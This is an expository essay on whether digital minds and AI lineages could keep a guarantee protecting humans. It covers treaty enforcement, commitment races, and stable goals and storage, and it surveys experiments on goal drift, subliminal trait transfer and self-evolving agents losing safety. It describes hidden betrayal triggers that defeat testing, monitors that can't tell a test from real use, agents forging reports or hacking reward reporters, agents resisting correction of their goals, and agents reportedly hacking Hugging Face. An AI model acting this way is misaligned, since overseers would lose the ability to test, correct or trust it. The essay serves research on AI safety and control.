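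Parties that distrust each other could try to build a bot together, making it transparent enough for both to understand. But the more skilful party might insert a Trojan horse, a hidden function that serves it later, and the method fails if the other party can't detect it. If the less skilful party instead designs the bot and the more skilful one inspects it, a hidden function is much less likely to go unnoticed. This fails if the less skilful party can't build a bot capable enough for the job. The inspector might also notice flaws in a weak design and keep them secret, and these can be as useful to it as a hidden function.

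In a treaty between humans and digital minds, humans would be the less skilled party. They might be unable to check an enforcement bot built jointly with the digital minds, and a bot they built alone might be unable to police minds that think faster and better than they do. Their best chance would come early, while they could still understand the machines they were negotiating with. Keeping the bot to its purpose through centuries of upgrades would be a separate design problem.

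### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Members of a lineage may have less need for treaties with one another. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to die for the group's aims. A superorganism could save a worker at its most alert, run a copy for each short task and then delete the copy. It could also try a new kind of training on a million copies and keep the best. Ordinary workers would try to escape such treatment. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, Shulman expects even a modest gain in productivity to let superorganisms outbid everyone else.

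The copies would also be loyal, because the group could test one saved state exhaustively, staff an army or police force with billions of copies of it, and replace each copy before experience changed its views. Shulman imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. A society of individuals would be horrified by those losses, but a superorganism could refill the captured hardware with copies and regard them as routine.

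Current AI systems offer a faint parallel. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, according to reports cited by Duclaux and colleagues. The reports don't establish why they did this, and an agent that gives up a run may not be giving up anything it values.

Shulman also describes how superorganisms could police one another without a treaty bot. Each would contribute copies to joint monitoring teams, and an open-source program would protect the team members from tampering. Any member could raise the alarm alone. Messages would have to be short and public to prevent hidden codes, and members would be regularly reset to a saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. Humans could in principle take part by sending emulations of people they trust, which would partly make up for their own lack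 of skill as inspectors.

In his blog reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that shared values make coordination easier but doubts that maintaining them on a large scale is worth the resources it takes. Values are better aligned within a body than within a species, and within a firm than within a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and finding and removing the resulting differences may take a lot of effort. A group that keeps returning to one saved state also loses what its copies learn. If one copy becomes an excellent lawyer and another an excellent engineer, there may be no easy way to merge them, and a single all-round template will be worse at each job than a specialist.

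Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains that Shulman attributes to self-sacrifice. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He concludes that groups with shared values might be somewhat larger than today's, but that nothing pushes them towards the size of a civilization.

Hanson's examples come from creatures that can't copy their minds, so they are weaker evidence about creatures that can. His point about lost learning is stronger, because it would hold for any lineage that couldn't merge its members' experience. If Hanson is right, digital minds will live in many modest groups that need ordinary law to deal with one another, and the same law could protect humans. If Shulman is right, humans will depend on the contents of a few saved states. A saved state that included the guarantee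 protecting humans could preserve it exactly in every copy. If the saved state lacked that guarantee, no copy would dissent.

### Agreements about humans without humans

Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination at one level can weaken it at another. If firms could form unbreakable cartels, they could defeat the government meant to regulate them. They also expect actors to find it easier to build enforcement bots for internal use than to agree on one with a rival. Each lineage could therefore become tightly united well before lineages could reach reliable agreements with each other, at a time when each was best able to resist a law protecting humans.

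An agreement between lineages could then help humans or exclude them. Suppose there are ten lineages, and each plays the prisoner's dilemma above with each of the other nine every year. All ten run a program that cooperates only with programs that respect human property. Each lineage earns 27 a year, and respecting human property costs it 0.01% of that, or 0.0027. If one lineage stopped respecting human property, it would save 0.0027, but the other nine would defect against it and its income would fall to 9. Even a lineage that cared nothing for humans would therefore keep respecting their property.

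The weakness is that program equilibrium only rules out gains from one lineage changing its program while the others keep theirs. If all ten lineages switched together to the same program without the clause, each would gain 0.0027 and lose nothing. The new agreement would be as stable as the old one. The switch would also remove the fear that supports property as a focal point.

Even a few sincere upholders could block the switch. Suppose one of the ten lineages values the guarantee and has bound itself to defect against any lineage that abandons it. Each of the others would then gain 0.0027 by switching and lose 2 in its dealings with that lineage. Any group that accounts for more than about 0.015% of the others' trade could deter switching in the same way. Binding commitments could let a small minority protect humans, provided that the rest can't conquer the minority, replace it as a trading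 partner or bind themselves first.

### The race to commit first

If the other nine lineages had already bound themselves to exclude anyone who insisted on the human clause, the sincere lineage would have to give way or see its income fall from 27 to 9. The side that commits first leaves the other to adapt, so both have a reason to commit early. Researchers call this a commitment race.

Suppose two lineages want a resource worth 100. Each can split it evenly, or bind itself in advance to take 80 or fight. If only one binds itself, the other does best to accept 20. If both do, they fight and each gets 10. Let *x* be the chance that the other side has already bound itself. Then the average payoffs are:

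- for binding oneself, 10*x* + 80(1 − *x*)
- for staying flexible, 20*x* + 50(1 − *x*)

A lineage does better by binding itself whenever *x*, the probability that the other lineage binds itself, is below 75%. If both lineages follow this reasoning until neither option is better, each binds itself 75% of the time. They then fight in 56% of cases, and each gets 27.5 on average, compared with 50 from an even split.

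Readable code doesn't solve this, because the advantage goes to whoever commits before reading the other's code. An agent might refuse to look at that code, or to think for long, so that nothing it learns can make it back down. A lineage could respond by binding itself to fight any demand for more than half, but the two sides may disagree about what counts as half. Barasz and colleagues also leave open how programs like theirs would settle on one of several possible agreements. The programs end up bargaining over which to adopt, and the theory doesn't determine the result. Bostrom and Shulman likewise expect AI to be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them, though they think it might discourage some hardball tactics.

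A commitment race could harm humans even if no digital mind meant to harm them. If two lineages both want humans protected, and either could do it alone with modest resources, each would still prefer that the other do it. Each therefore has a reason to announce an irrevocable policy of never protecting humans. If both announce it at the same moment, nobody protects the humans. Humans could hardly intervene in time, because at a speed-up factor of 1,000, the lineages would experience about a year while a person slept on an offer for one night.

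### What humans can't check or punish

Digital minds might be transparent to each other and opaque to humans. Duclaux and colleagues prove a result that applies to such one-sided cases, where one player can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side. In any equilibrium where each side settles on one program, that player does whatever is best for itself given the other's action. Reading its code doesn't help the other side, which can't make its response depend on how the player will actually behave. In a single round of Salib and Goldstein's game, digital minds would therefore attack if humans couldn't tell them apart from honest ones.

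Testing copies of a digital mind would give humans only limited protection. Suppose a mind would betray them in one situation in a million. Ten thousand random tests would have a 1% chance of catching it, but three million would have a 95% chance, and copying makes three million tests practical. If the betrayal is triggered by something testers can't reproduce, such as a coded message or proof that humans have lost control of their weapons, no number of tests will find it. As Duclaux and colleagues observe, tests deter cheating only if a program can't tell them from real situations.

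Humans might have AI advisers read the code for them, but they would then need to know whether to trust the advisers. Even an honest adviser would be of limited use if humans had nothing to withhold from a cheat. Humans with a hundredth of a per cent of resources and no part in production would have to rely on others to punish cheats. Bostrom and Shulman note that threatening individuals wouldn't deter groups whose members will sacrifice themselves, and suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at the creators of such minds.

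### From small programs to minds

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long. Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ("In a word, no, not yet"). They assume that each side can be certain it is reading the other's true code, and they concede that the computations might be hopelessly long. A lineage that showed its partners one program and ran another would defeat the scheme, so someone would have to inspect the hardware as well.

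Duclaux and colleagues needed two months and about 159,000 lines to write machine-checked proofs of how their small programs play one another, even with language models doing most of the work. A few match-ups still depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. Today's language models are far more complicated than these programs, with behaviour that depends on billions of learned numbers. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into models' inner workings will reveal which parts others could reason about. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. This is far more practical, but an approximate reading can't rule out a rare betrayal as a proof can.

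Digital minds might avoid the difficulty by binding their assets instead of themselves. Several lineages could place a large stake under the control of a short program that pays humans every year and destroys the share of any lineage that takes human property. Everyone, including humans, could read the program. But it would need reliable reports of who had taken what, and the lineages would still need a trustworthy judge to decide disputed cases. The program would also deter a lineage only while the lineage valued its share more than whatever it could seize.

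## Design arguments: keeping goals fixed through copying and self-modification

A lineage could sign an agreement to protect humans and later edit away the values that made it sign. Several researchers think capable agents would rarely choose to do this, and engineers could make accidental changes to those values almost impossible.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Suppose a mind wants humans to stay well off, and someone offers it an upgrade that would make it faster but indifferent to people. The mind can predict that its upgraded self would do less for humans, and it judges that future by its current values, so it refuses. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals this way unless their designers took steps to prevent it.

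Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the term "goal-content integrity" for keeping an agent's final goals unchanged. Final goals are the things an agent values for their own sake. He leaves out subgoals because any sensible agent changes them as it learns. For software, he thinks, keeping the same final goals may matter more than keeping the same body, since a program can move to new hardware, swap memories and redesign its personality.

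A lineage that respects human property only because it fears losing trading partners treats that respect as a means to an end. It would stop respecting human property once the fear disappeared, and goal-content integrity, the tendency of agents to preserve their final goals, would not prevent this. The argument from goal-content integrity therefore covers only lineages that value human welfare or promise-keeping for its own sake.

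Even those lineages might change their goals on purpose. Bostrom notes that an agent may alter its final goals to impress others who can read them, for instance by making itself truly value its past commitments so that partners will trust it. This could strengthen a promise to humans, but a lineage could also drop that promise to please a powerful partner who objected to it. An agent might also want to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one.

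In Bostrom's remaining case, storage, an agent has reason to delete part of its goals if keeping that part uses more resources than it is likely to be worth. Suppose a probe spends one unit of energy a year checking its plans against the human guarantee. Each year it has one chance in a million of meeting a situation where the guarantee affects something worth 1,000 units to it. The guarantee is then worth a thousandth of a unit a year to the probe, but checking it uses a full unit. A lineage settling galaxies that no human will ever visit might delete the guarantee without any ill will, and its descendants would lack it if they ever came back.

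### Three ways to evaluate a change to oneself

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the informal argument into mathematics. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that sets the goals or decision rule the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change to itself at any time.

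Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to change its own goal so that every situation counts as a perfect score. Suppose it has ten games left, of which it will win six if it keeps caring about chess and none if it stops. Whether it types the command depends on how its designers built it to evaluate the future.

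| Type of agent | How it evaluates a change | Expected score without the change | Expected score with it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | By its present goals, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 6 | 6 | Doesn't care either way |
| Realistic | By its present goals, foreseeing that it will play differently | 6 | 0 | Refuses |

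A hedonistic mind tasked with keeping humans well off would edit itself to be content whatever happened to them. An ignorant one might accidentally destroy its concern for humans while cleaning up its code. Only the realistic agent keeps its goals, and Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of it will serve the original goals as well as the original agent would have. Hibbard's earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that the agent would change itself only when it had something to gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that assumption, so their result holds even if the agent breaks ties at random.

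Everitt and colleagues describe the realistic agent's good performance as nearly a tautology. The more useful finding may be how easily designers could build one of the other kinds of agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains many AI systems to maximize a reward signal, can produce the hedonistic kind.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and it doesn't cover changes made by other people. It doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its own evidence either. A realistic chess-playing agent won't change its goal, but it might hack the program that reports who won. Similarly, a mind that valued reports of human well-being might keep that value forever and forge the reports.

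### Storing a judge along with the rule

A society that has to apply a promise for a million years is very different from an ideal reasoner with a mathematical goal. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a report that the research organisation Forethought republished in 2023, asks whether anyone could build an institution that would apply a promise for that long. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

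A written rule preserves very little of what its writers meant. Finnveden and colleagues observe that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has created. Digital minds could store a whole mind along with the text, such as an emulation of someone who helped to write the guarantee, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the people the guarantee protects. When a new case came up, the institution would start this judge from its saved state, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. Because the judge would start from the same state each time, its values could not drift between cases.

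The explanation could sway the judge, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several copies of the judge, giving each the evidence in a different order and letting them compare conclusions. If the rulings depended on the order, the institution would know that something irrelevant was influencing them.

The minds that do the daily work need experience, so they can't start afresh every morning. The proposal is to supervise them. Copies that have learned less would approve the plans of copies that have learned more, and testers would put workers through simulated crises without telling them the crises weren't real. Tools for reading a mind's internal computations might reveal a worker trying to work out whether it was being tested. Workers who didn't need long memories would often return to a tested state.

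Independent votes would remove random drift. If each of nine judges has a 1% chance of misreading the guarantee, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that most of them misread it is about one in 80 million. But a clever argument that persuades one judge may persuade all nine, since they began as copies of the same mind. The institution could refuse to consider such an argument. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy, or all technological progress, to avoid questions that its founders hadn't settled. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would go so far.

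### Voting away copying errors

All of this requires the stored judge to stay the same, which is a fairly well understood engineering problem. Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and stray radiation or a hardware fault occasionally flips one. To correct these errors, a system can keep several copies of every bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value.

Finnveden estimated how many copies a very long-lived file would need. He took an error rate reported for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10^−11 flips per bit per day, and assumed that the copies of each bit are reset to their majority value every day. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if two flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3*p*², where *p* is the error rate. With five copies, three must flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the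 chance is 10*p*³. The table gives the results for a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) over a billion years.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit goes wrong in a billion years | Expected errors in the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nearly every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | 1 in 4 billion | About 2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 80 billion billion | 0.0001 |

With five copies, the chance that any bit of the file is wrong after a billion years is therefore about 1 in 10,000. Each added pair of copies multiplies the daily risk by a number on the order of *p*, so a little extra storage reduces the risk greatly.

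Fires, earthquakes and technicians' mistakes can destroy a whole computer at once. Finnveden supposed that a site has a 0.1% daily chance of losing its data and that someone replaces it within a day. With five sites, the chance of never losing all of them on the same day is 99.96% over a billion years. Combining the two safeguards takes 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for a lineage that protected all its data this way, but a lineage with a billion petabytes of storage could protect one petabyte of stored judges with an extra 24 parts in a billion of its capacity. Storage therefore adds almost nothing to the competitive disadvantage of upholding the norm.

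The calculation depends on errors being independent. Suppose a faulty software update has one chance in a million each year of corrupting every copy at every site. Such a failure would be more likely than not within a million years, and keeping a hundred copies instead of five would not reduce that risk. The scheme also needs a working civilization to supply power and replace worn-out hardware.

### Keeping outsiders from interfering

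Finnveden and colleagues next consider the threat that enemies and disasters would pose to a hypothetical dominant institution with uncontested military and economic superiority and as many loyal AI workers as it wants. It wouldn't depend on anyone's cooperation, so a strike or an army mutiny couldn't bring it down. But it would still have to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

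They think it could even assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. The price would have to fall a great deal, which they expect, but they also suspect that much less surveillance would be enough.

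They are less worried about natural disasters. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a given century. A civilization that faced this risk every century probably wouldn't last a million years. But digital minds don't catch diseases, and with nuclear power or stored energy they could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid strike. The humans in their care would still need food, so an institution could survive while the people it was meant to protect starved.

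Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. Setting aside encounters with alien civilizations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%. They are most confident that the institution could preserve information and resist attack. They can't rule out every source of drift, so they are less sure that AI systems would stay motivated to follow the original values.

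In their institution, digital minds are the staff of a dominant power, whereas in the century-long example they are most of the population. There, the citizens themselves would undergo regular resets, secret tests and constant supervision. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that such treatment could be a moral catastrophe if the minds can suffer, although they think designers might create minds that it doesn't harm. Citizens who resented this treatment would have a motive to abolish the system, and perhaps the guarantee with it.

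### Changes that happen after a perfect copy

As Shulman noted, comparing stored copies won't reveal that a mind has changed its views through learning. A lineage could also lose a norm in other ways, even after a perfect copy.

**Learning on the job.** A digital mind that manages a colony for 50 subjective years will pick up habits, friendships and opinions that its saved state lacked. Resetting it would restore its loyalty but erase the skill it had gained, the loss Hanson emphasised in his reply to Shulman. Supervisors can reduce the risk of disloyalty, but the more a supervisor learns in order to understand a decision, the more it is exposed to whatever changed the mind it supervises.

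Two forks that start out identical may come to differ because one polices human territory and the other trades with lineages that want that territory. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that workers needn't each perfectly understand the institution's values, as long as they want to do what a central group of judges would decide and ask when they are unsure. But a fork 1,000 light years from the judges would wait 2,000 years for an answer, or two million years of thought if it runs 1,000 times as fast as a human. It would have to carry its own judges, and the two sets of judges could come to apply the rules differently. Finnveden and colleagues propose agreeing beforehand on a procedure for settling such differences if the two groups meet again, and storing it exactly.

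Emulations raise another difficulty. Even perfect copying can create conflicting goals, because humans care partly about themselves in particular. If someone who wants to be rich makes an exact copy, both versions want to be rich, and they may fight over the same money.

After a few centuries, somebody will have to decide whether a person with a half-digital brain counts as human, and whether a black hole's energy counts as a resource under a guarantee whose drafters had only land and sunlight in mind. Finnveden and colleagues accept that it can be unclear whether such a ruling shows drift or a proper response to new facts. As one test, they suggest giving a less informed copy of the judge a short, accurate account of the ruling. If the copy is certain that the ruling breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the institution should suspect drift. But short accounts can make good decisions sound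 terrible, so the copy would need a very high standard for objecting.

If an intruder alters one or two of five copies of a file, a majority vote restores the original, but if the owner deliberately alters three, the vote spreads the new version to the rest. Humans would therefore want the copies to have separate custodians. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of being bribed or captured in a given century, and the society appoints new ones every hundred years. If they fail independently, the chance that at least three fail in the same century is a little under 1%, but the chance of this happening at least once in 10,000 years is about 58%. Custodians fail far more often than memory chips, and their failures may not be independent, because an attacker who corrupts one may find it easier to corrupt the next.

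A digital mind's file may be useless to a successor built on a different design, so the lineage would have to teach the new mind the old values and then check that it had learned them. If each redesign had a 1% chance of failing to pass on those values, they would have only a 13% chance of surviving 200 redesigns. If the chance of failure were 0.01%, they would have a 98% chance. It would help to have the original judges test every new design, instead of comparing it with its immediate predecessor, because small differences then couldn't add up unnoticed. But the original judges might not understand a much more capable mind. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each generation only slightly stronger than the last and having several testers examine it, or not improving the technology at all. A dominant institution could be that cautious, but a lineage with rivals might not be able to.

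### Whether goals can have a file of their own

Most of these difficulties would shrink if a mind stored its goals separately from everything else. Members of a lineage could then learn freely while error correction protected the goal file, and their values would normally last without supervision. The realistic agent in the mathematical model works this way, since its goal is a separate function that learning does not change.

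Finnveden and colleagues think designers might manage such a separation, but mostly plan for the possibility that designers can't. Humans are the only general intelligence anyone has studied, and human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. An emulation would inherit that arrangement. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But a mind could combine great intelligence with kindness to humans without having a part that contains only the kindness, so the thesis doesn't support separation, though it is sometimes taken to.

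Separating a mind's goals from the part that learns might not be enough. A rule in the goal file against taking human property depends on the concepts "human" and "property", and the mind's understanding of these would be in the part that learns. If the mind concludes from experience that people with brain implants aren't human, its behaviour changes even though the goal file stays the same. To prevent this, designers would have to freeze the concepts too, but the mind would then be poor at recognising humans who had changed. Researchers can measure how much the values of present AI models shift as they learn.

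### The same protection for a bad norm

The same engineering could preserve bad norms as well as good ones. Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, agrees that digital rulers could preserve their values almost perfectly and regards this as a threat. It gives the example of North Korea, whose regime has tried to keep its ideology the same, but whose successive leaders have differed in personality, health and competence. A digital dictator could stay in power without a successor. If such a ruler were hostile to humans, error correction would prevent the accidents that have often ended human tyrannies.

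A well-meant guarantee could do harm in the same way. Suppose the drafters limit it to "persons born on Earth" and never think of children born on Mars. A realistic agent would resist any correction to the wording, because its present goals don't include those children. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent would oppose its own designers if they tried to fix a mistake in its goals. An agent built to keep learning what people value could have the same fault, since it might rewrite itself to stop learning.

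Finnveden and colleagues think it may be best to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But if the digital minds vote, the procedure that lets them extend the guarantee to the children on Mars also lets them repeal it. A veto would let humans block repeal by the majority, but also corrections that digital minds needed. The drafters would have to decide which risk was worse while knowing very little about the society their choice would govern.

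### From possible to likely

The report on lock-in is explicitly about feasibility, so its estimate of at least 20% is the probability that a trillion-year society could exist, not that one will. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that the future depends heavily on early choices, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. They also assume that people will have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. A dominant institution could solve an easier version of that problem, because it could ban untrustworthy competitors and take its time, but nobody has solved it yet.

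They do offer reasons why some people might want lasting institutions. Some past dictators seem to have wanted permanent influence, and many groups would like to rule out certain catastrophes for good. A very rich society might need only a small share of its wealth to stay stable, and it could secure itself in stages, first for decades and then for centuries. They also argue that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, it would more likely than not do so within 700 years. This reasoning doesn't establish which values the society would have then, or whether they would include protecting humans.

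Engineers could prevent accidental corruption of a stored norm at little expense, which answers the objection that all values, including a guarantee protecting humans, must decay with time. This does not establish how likely lineages are to choose to store that norm, keep their judges honest and let the judges overrule them. Finnveden and colleagues consider getting different powers to agree a much larger obstacle than the expense, although they speculate that jointly designed AI systems could make compromises easier to enforce.

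## Experiments on whether today's AI models keep their values

Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how an AI model behaves. Today's models have no separate file for their goals, but a written instruction called the system prompt gives them a goal for the job at hand. Researchers can change the weights or the prompt, or leave both alone and put the model under pressure, and then measure how its behaviour changes.

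### Keeping to a goal during a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt told the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and the available shares forced it to choose between the two. News stories and emails then argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the model to change. The drift score measured how much less of the budget went to companies that fit the assigned goal than in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, scored 0.2.

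Models simply told to maximize profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, while those told to minimize emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Adding a few sentences saying that the assigned goal was the model's only goal greatly reduced the drift in every case. Emails that appealed to the model's helpfulness, for instance by describing a pension fund in trouble, caused more drift than blunt demands. Pleas on behalf of needy digital minds might likewise endanger a promise to humans more than threats would.

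Arike and colleagues also told models to pursue profit for a while so that they could cut emissions later, and then to switch back. This is a small-scale version of the strategy-stealing plan. All four models drifted more after longer periods of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini had drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. In general, the models had more trouble selling old holdings than buying the right new ones. A lineage in that position might stop taking human land without returning what it had already taken.

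Arike and colleagues take their results as suggestive evidence that models drift by copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. When they kept the profit-seeking spell but replaced the model's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. Losing track of its instructions as the text gets longer doesn't seem to be the cause, since most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the spell with meaningless filler of the same length.

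Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B through 30 quarters of pressure to give up profit and found almost no drift. They then gave each model the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had it continue for ten more quarters under the same system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Some others could identify the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version that included a long period of pursuing a temporary goal.

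In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt halfway through, reversing the model's legitimate goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Both had withstood 30 quarters of argument, but this may have been partly because they tend to continue whatever their record contains. A model with this tendency will also keep breaking a promise once its record contains violations. This would be a serious weakness in a fork that takes over a colony whose previous managers had begun to encroach on human property, because the fork would inherit their files along with the rule they broke.

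The effect varies with the task. In a simulated emergency room where models had to put insured patients first whatever their condition, nearly all the models recovered from a bad record. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that programming agents broke some of the constraints in their prompts much more readily than others, depending partly on how well the constraint fitted the values they already had. A norm protecting humans would presumably last longer in minds whose training inclined them to it than in minds that only had it in their instructions.

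### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Companies increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, so one model's values can affect the next. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the text is unrelated to those values, an effect called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers often came to prefer owls too.

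In those experiments, the teacher passed on the trait only if it and the student shared a base model, meaning the same trained starting point, or had base models that behaved alike. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this: if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student further from the teacher by the measure on which the teacher was trained. Training the student to produce the teacher's numbers may therefore also move it towards the teacher's preferences. The same adjustment to the weights has a different effect in a different base model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found weaker transfer between different base models.

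Most of these experiments stopped after one student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The researchers trained the first teacher on 90 examples that named the owl as a favourite. Each generation wrote lists of numbers, a filter removed anything containing words, and a fresh copy of the base model was trained on the rest to become the next generation.

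| Generation | Answers about animals that mentioned an owl |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0% |
| Teacher | 100% |
| First student | 55.6% |
| Tenth student | 21.1% |

Over the last five generations, the rate fell by about 7% of its value per generation. At that pace it would be about 5% after another twenty generations, but the loss per generation was shrinking, and Vo and colleagues say that ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would vanish or settle at some low level. Their figures probably overstate how well the trait lasts, because they picked two of the three chains on the basis that the teachers' output mostly passed the filter. In a chain whose teacher mostly wrote text instead of numbers, the trait died out.

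The trait could also be present without showing in a model's answers. When the experimenters removed the standard system prompt, none of the 180 answers from the tenth generation mentioned owls, but the models' internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the original teachers on every question. Adding the shift from a tenth-generation student to an untouched base model made the base model mention owls in 19% of answers under the same conditions. An inspector who only asked questions could therefore miss an inherited trait, whether it was loyalty or hostility to humans.

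Other researchers think subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small set of corrections to add to them. The effect faded with too few or too many corrections, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. In one setting, a student chose the wolf 50% of the time when the prompts matched and 13% when it was tested with an empty prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

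Students can also copy a teacher's preferences inexactly. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, and their preference for these often grew more than their preference for the favourite itself. If values transfer in the same way, the successors of a mind that cares about humans could end up caring about something similar, such as humanlike minds in general. Harmful traits can pass on as well. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites later experiments in which students picked up misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what the developers intended.

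Forks of one digital mind would automatically meet the shared-base condition, so they could pass traits to one another through routine data that would pass inspection. A lineage with a different design would be much less exposed. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that a lineage could limit the risk by changing its training method, if it knew about the problem.

### Agents that change themselves

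Some AI agents now improve by storing lessons from past work, writing their own tools, reorganizing how they work or retraining on material they produced. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how each kind of change affected safety.

In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies that worked. Nobody tried to corrupt it. The experimenters then asked it to write harmful programs, once without its notes and once with them. In another experiment, a method called AFlow searched for the most effective way for an agent to organize its coding work.

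| What changed | Harmful requests refused before | Refused after | Refused after a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Organization of the work | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The fix for the stored strategies was to instruct the agent to treat them as references, not rules. In the second case, the agent followed a seemingly harmless new procedure of making three attempts at each task and then combining them. The combining step favoured the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful. The fix was to instruct the agent to pay attention to safety when combining attempts. Neither fix returned the agent to its original level of safety.

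Agents that retrained their own weights became less safe in every case tested, even when the training material they had written contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one such model, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

A customer-service agent with memory changed much more abruptly. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions jumped. Regular tests would work better against gradual changes, because a sudden one could do damage between tests.

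These results are about refusing harmful requests, a trained and perhaps shallow behaviour that a mind could lose and still care about people. But the way the agents lost it doesn't depend on what the norm is. They kept whatever improved their results, and refusing harmful requests didn't help them fix bugs, so nothing in the process protected it. Respect for human property would be just as useless for most of the work that digital minds do.

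In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) reset only an agent's values, by restoring a short written statement of them before each round of work. Claude Opus 5 improved its own programs over 15 sessions on each of six tasks, with ten runs for every statement. The statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. Agents told to value openness to change did better than agents with no stated values, and agents told to value conservation did worse. A control text of similar length about unrelated matters made no clear difference.

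The statement closest to a human-protective norm is the one for self-transcendence, Schwartz's term for values that put the welfare of others above one's own interests. Over all the tasks, agents without stated values beat agents given this statement in about 58% of comparisons, which is barely distinguishable from chance. But the effect varied widely by task. Self-transcendence helped agents pack circles into a square and hurt them badly in a number puzzle. Caring about others may therefore make agents perform worse on some tasks, even when nobody has to give anything away.

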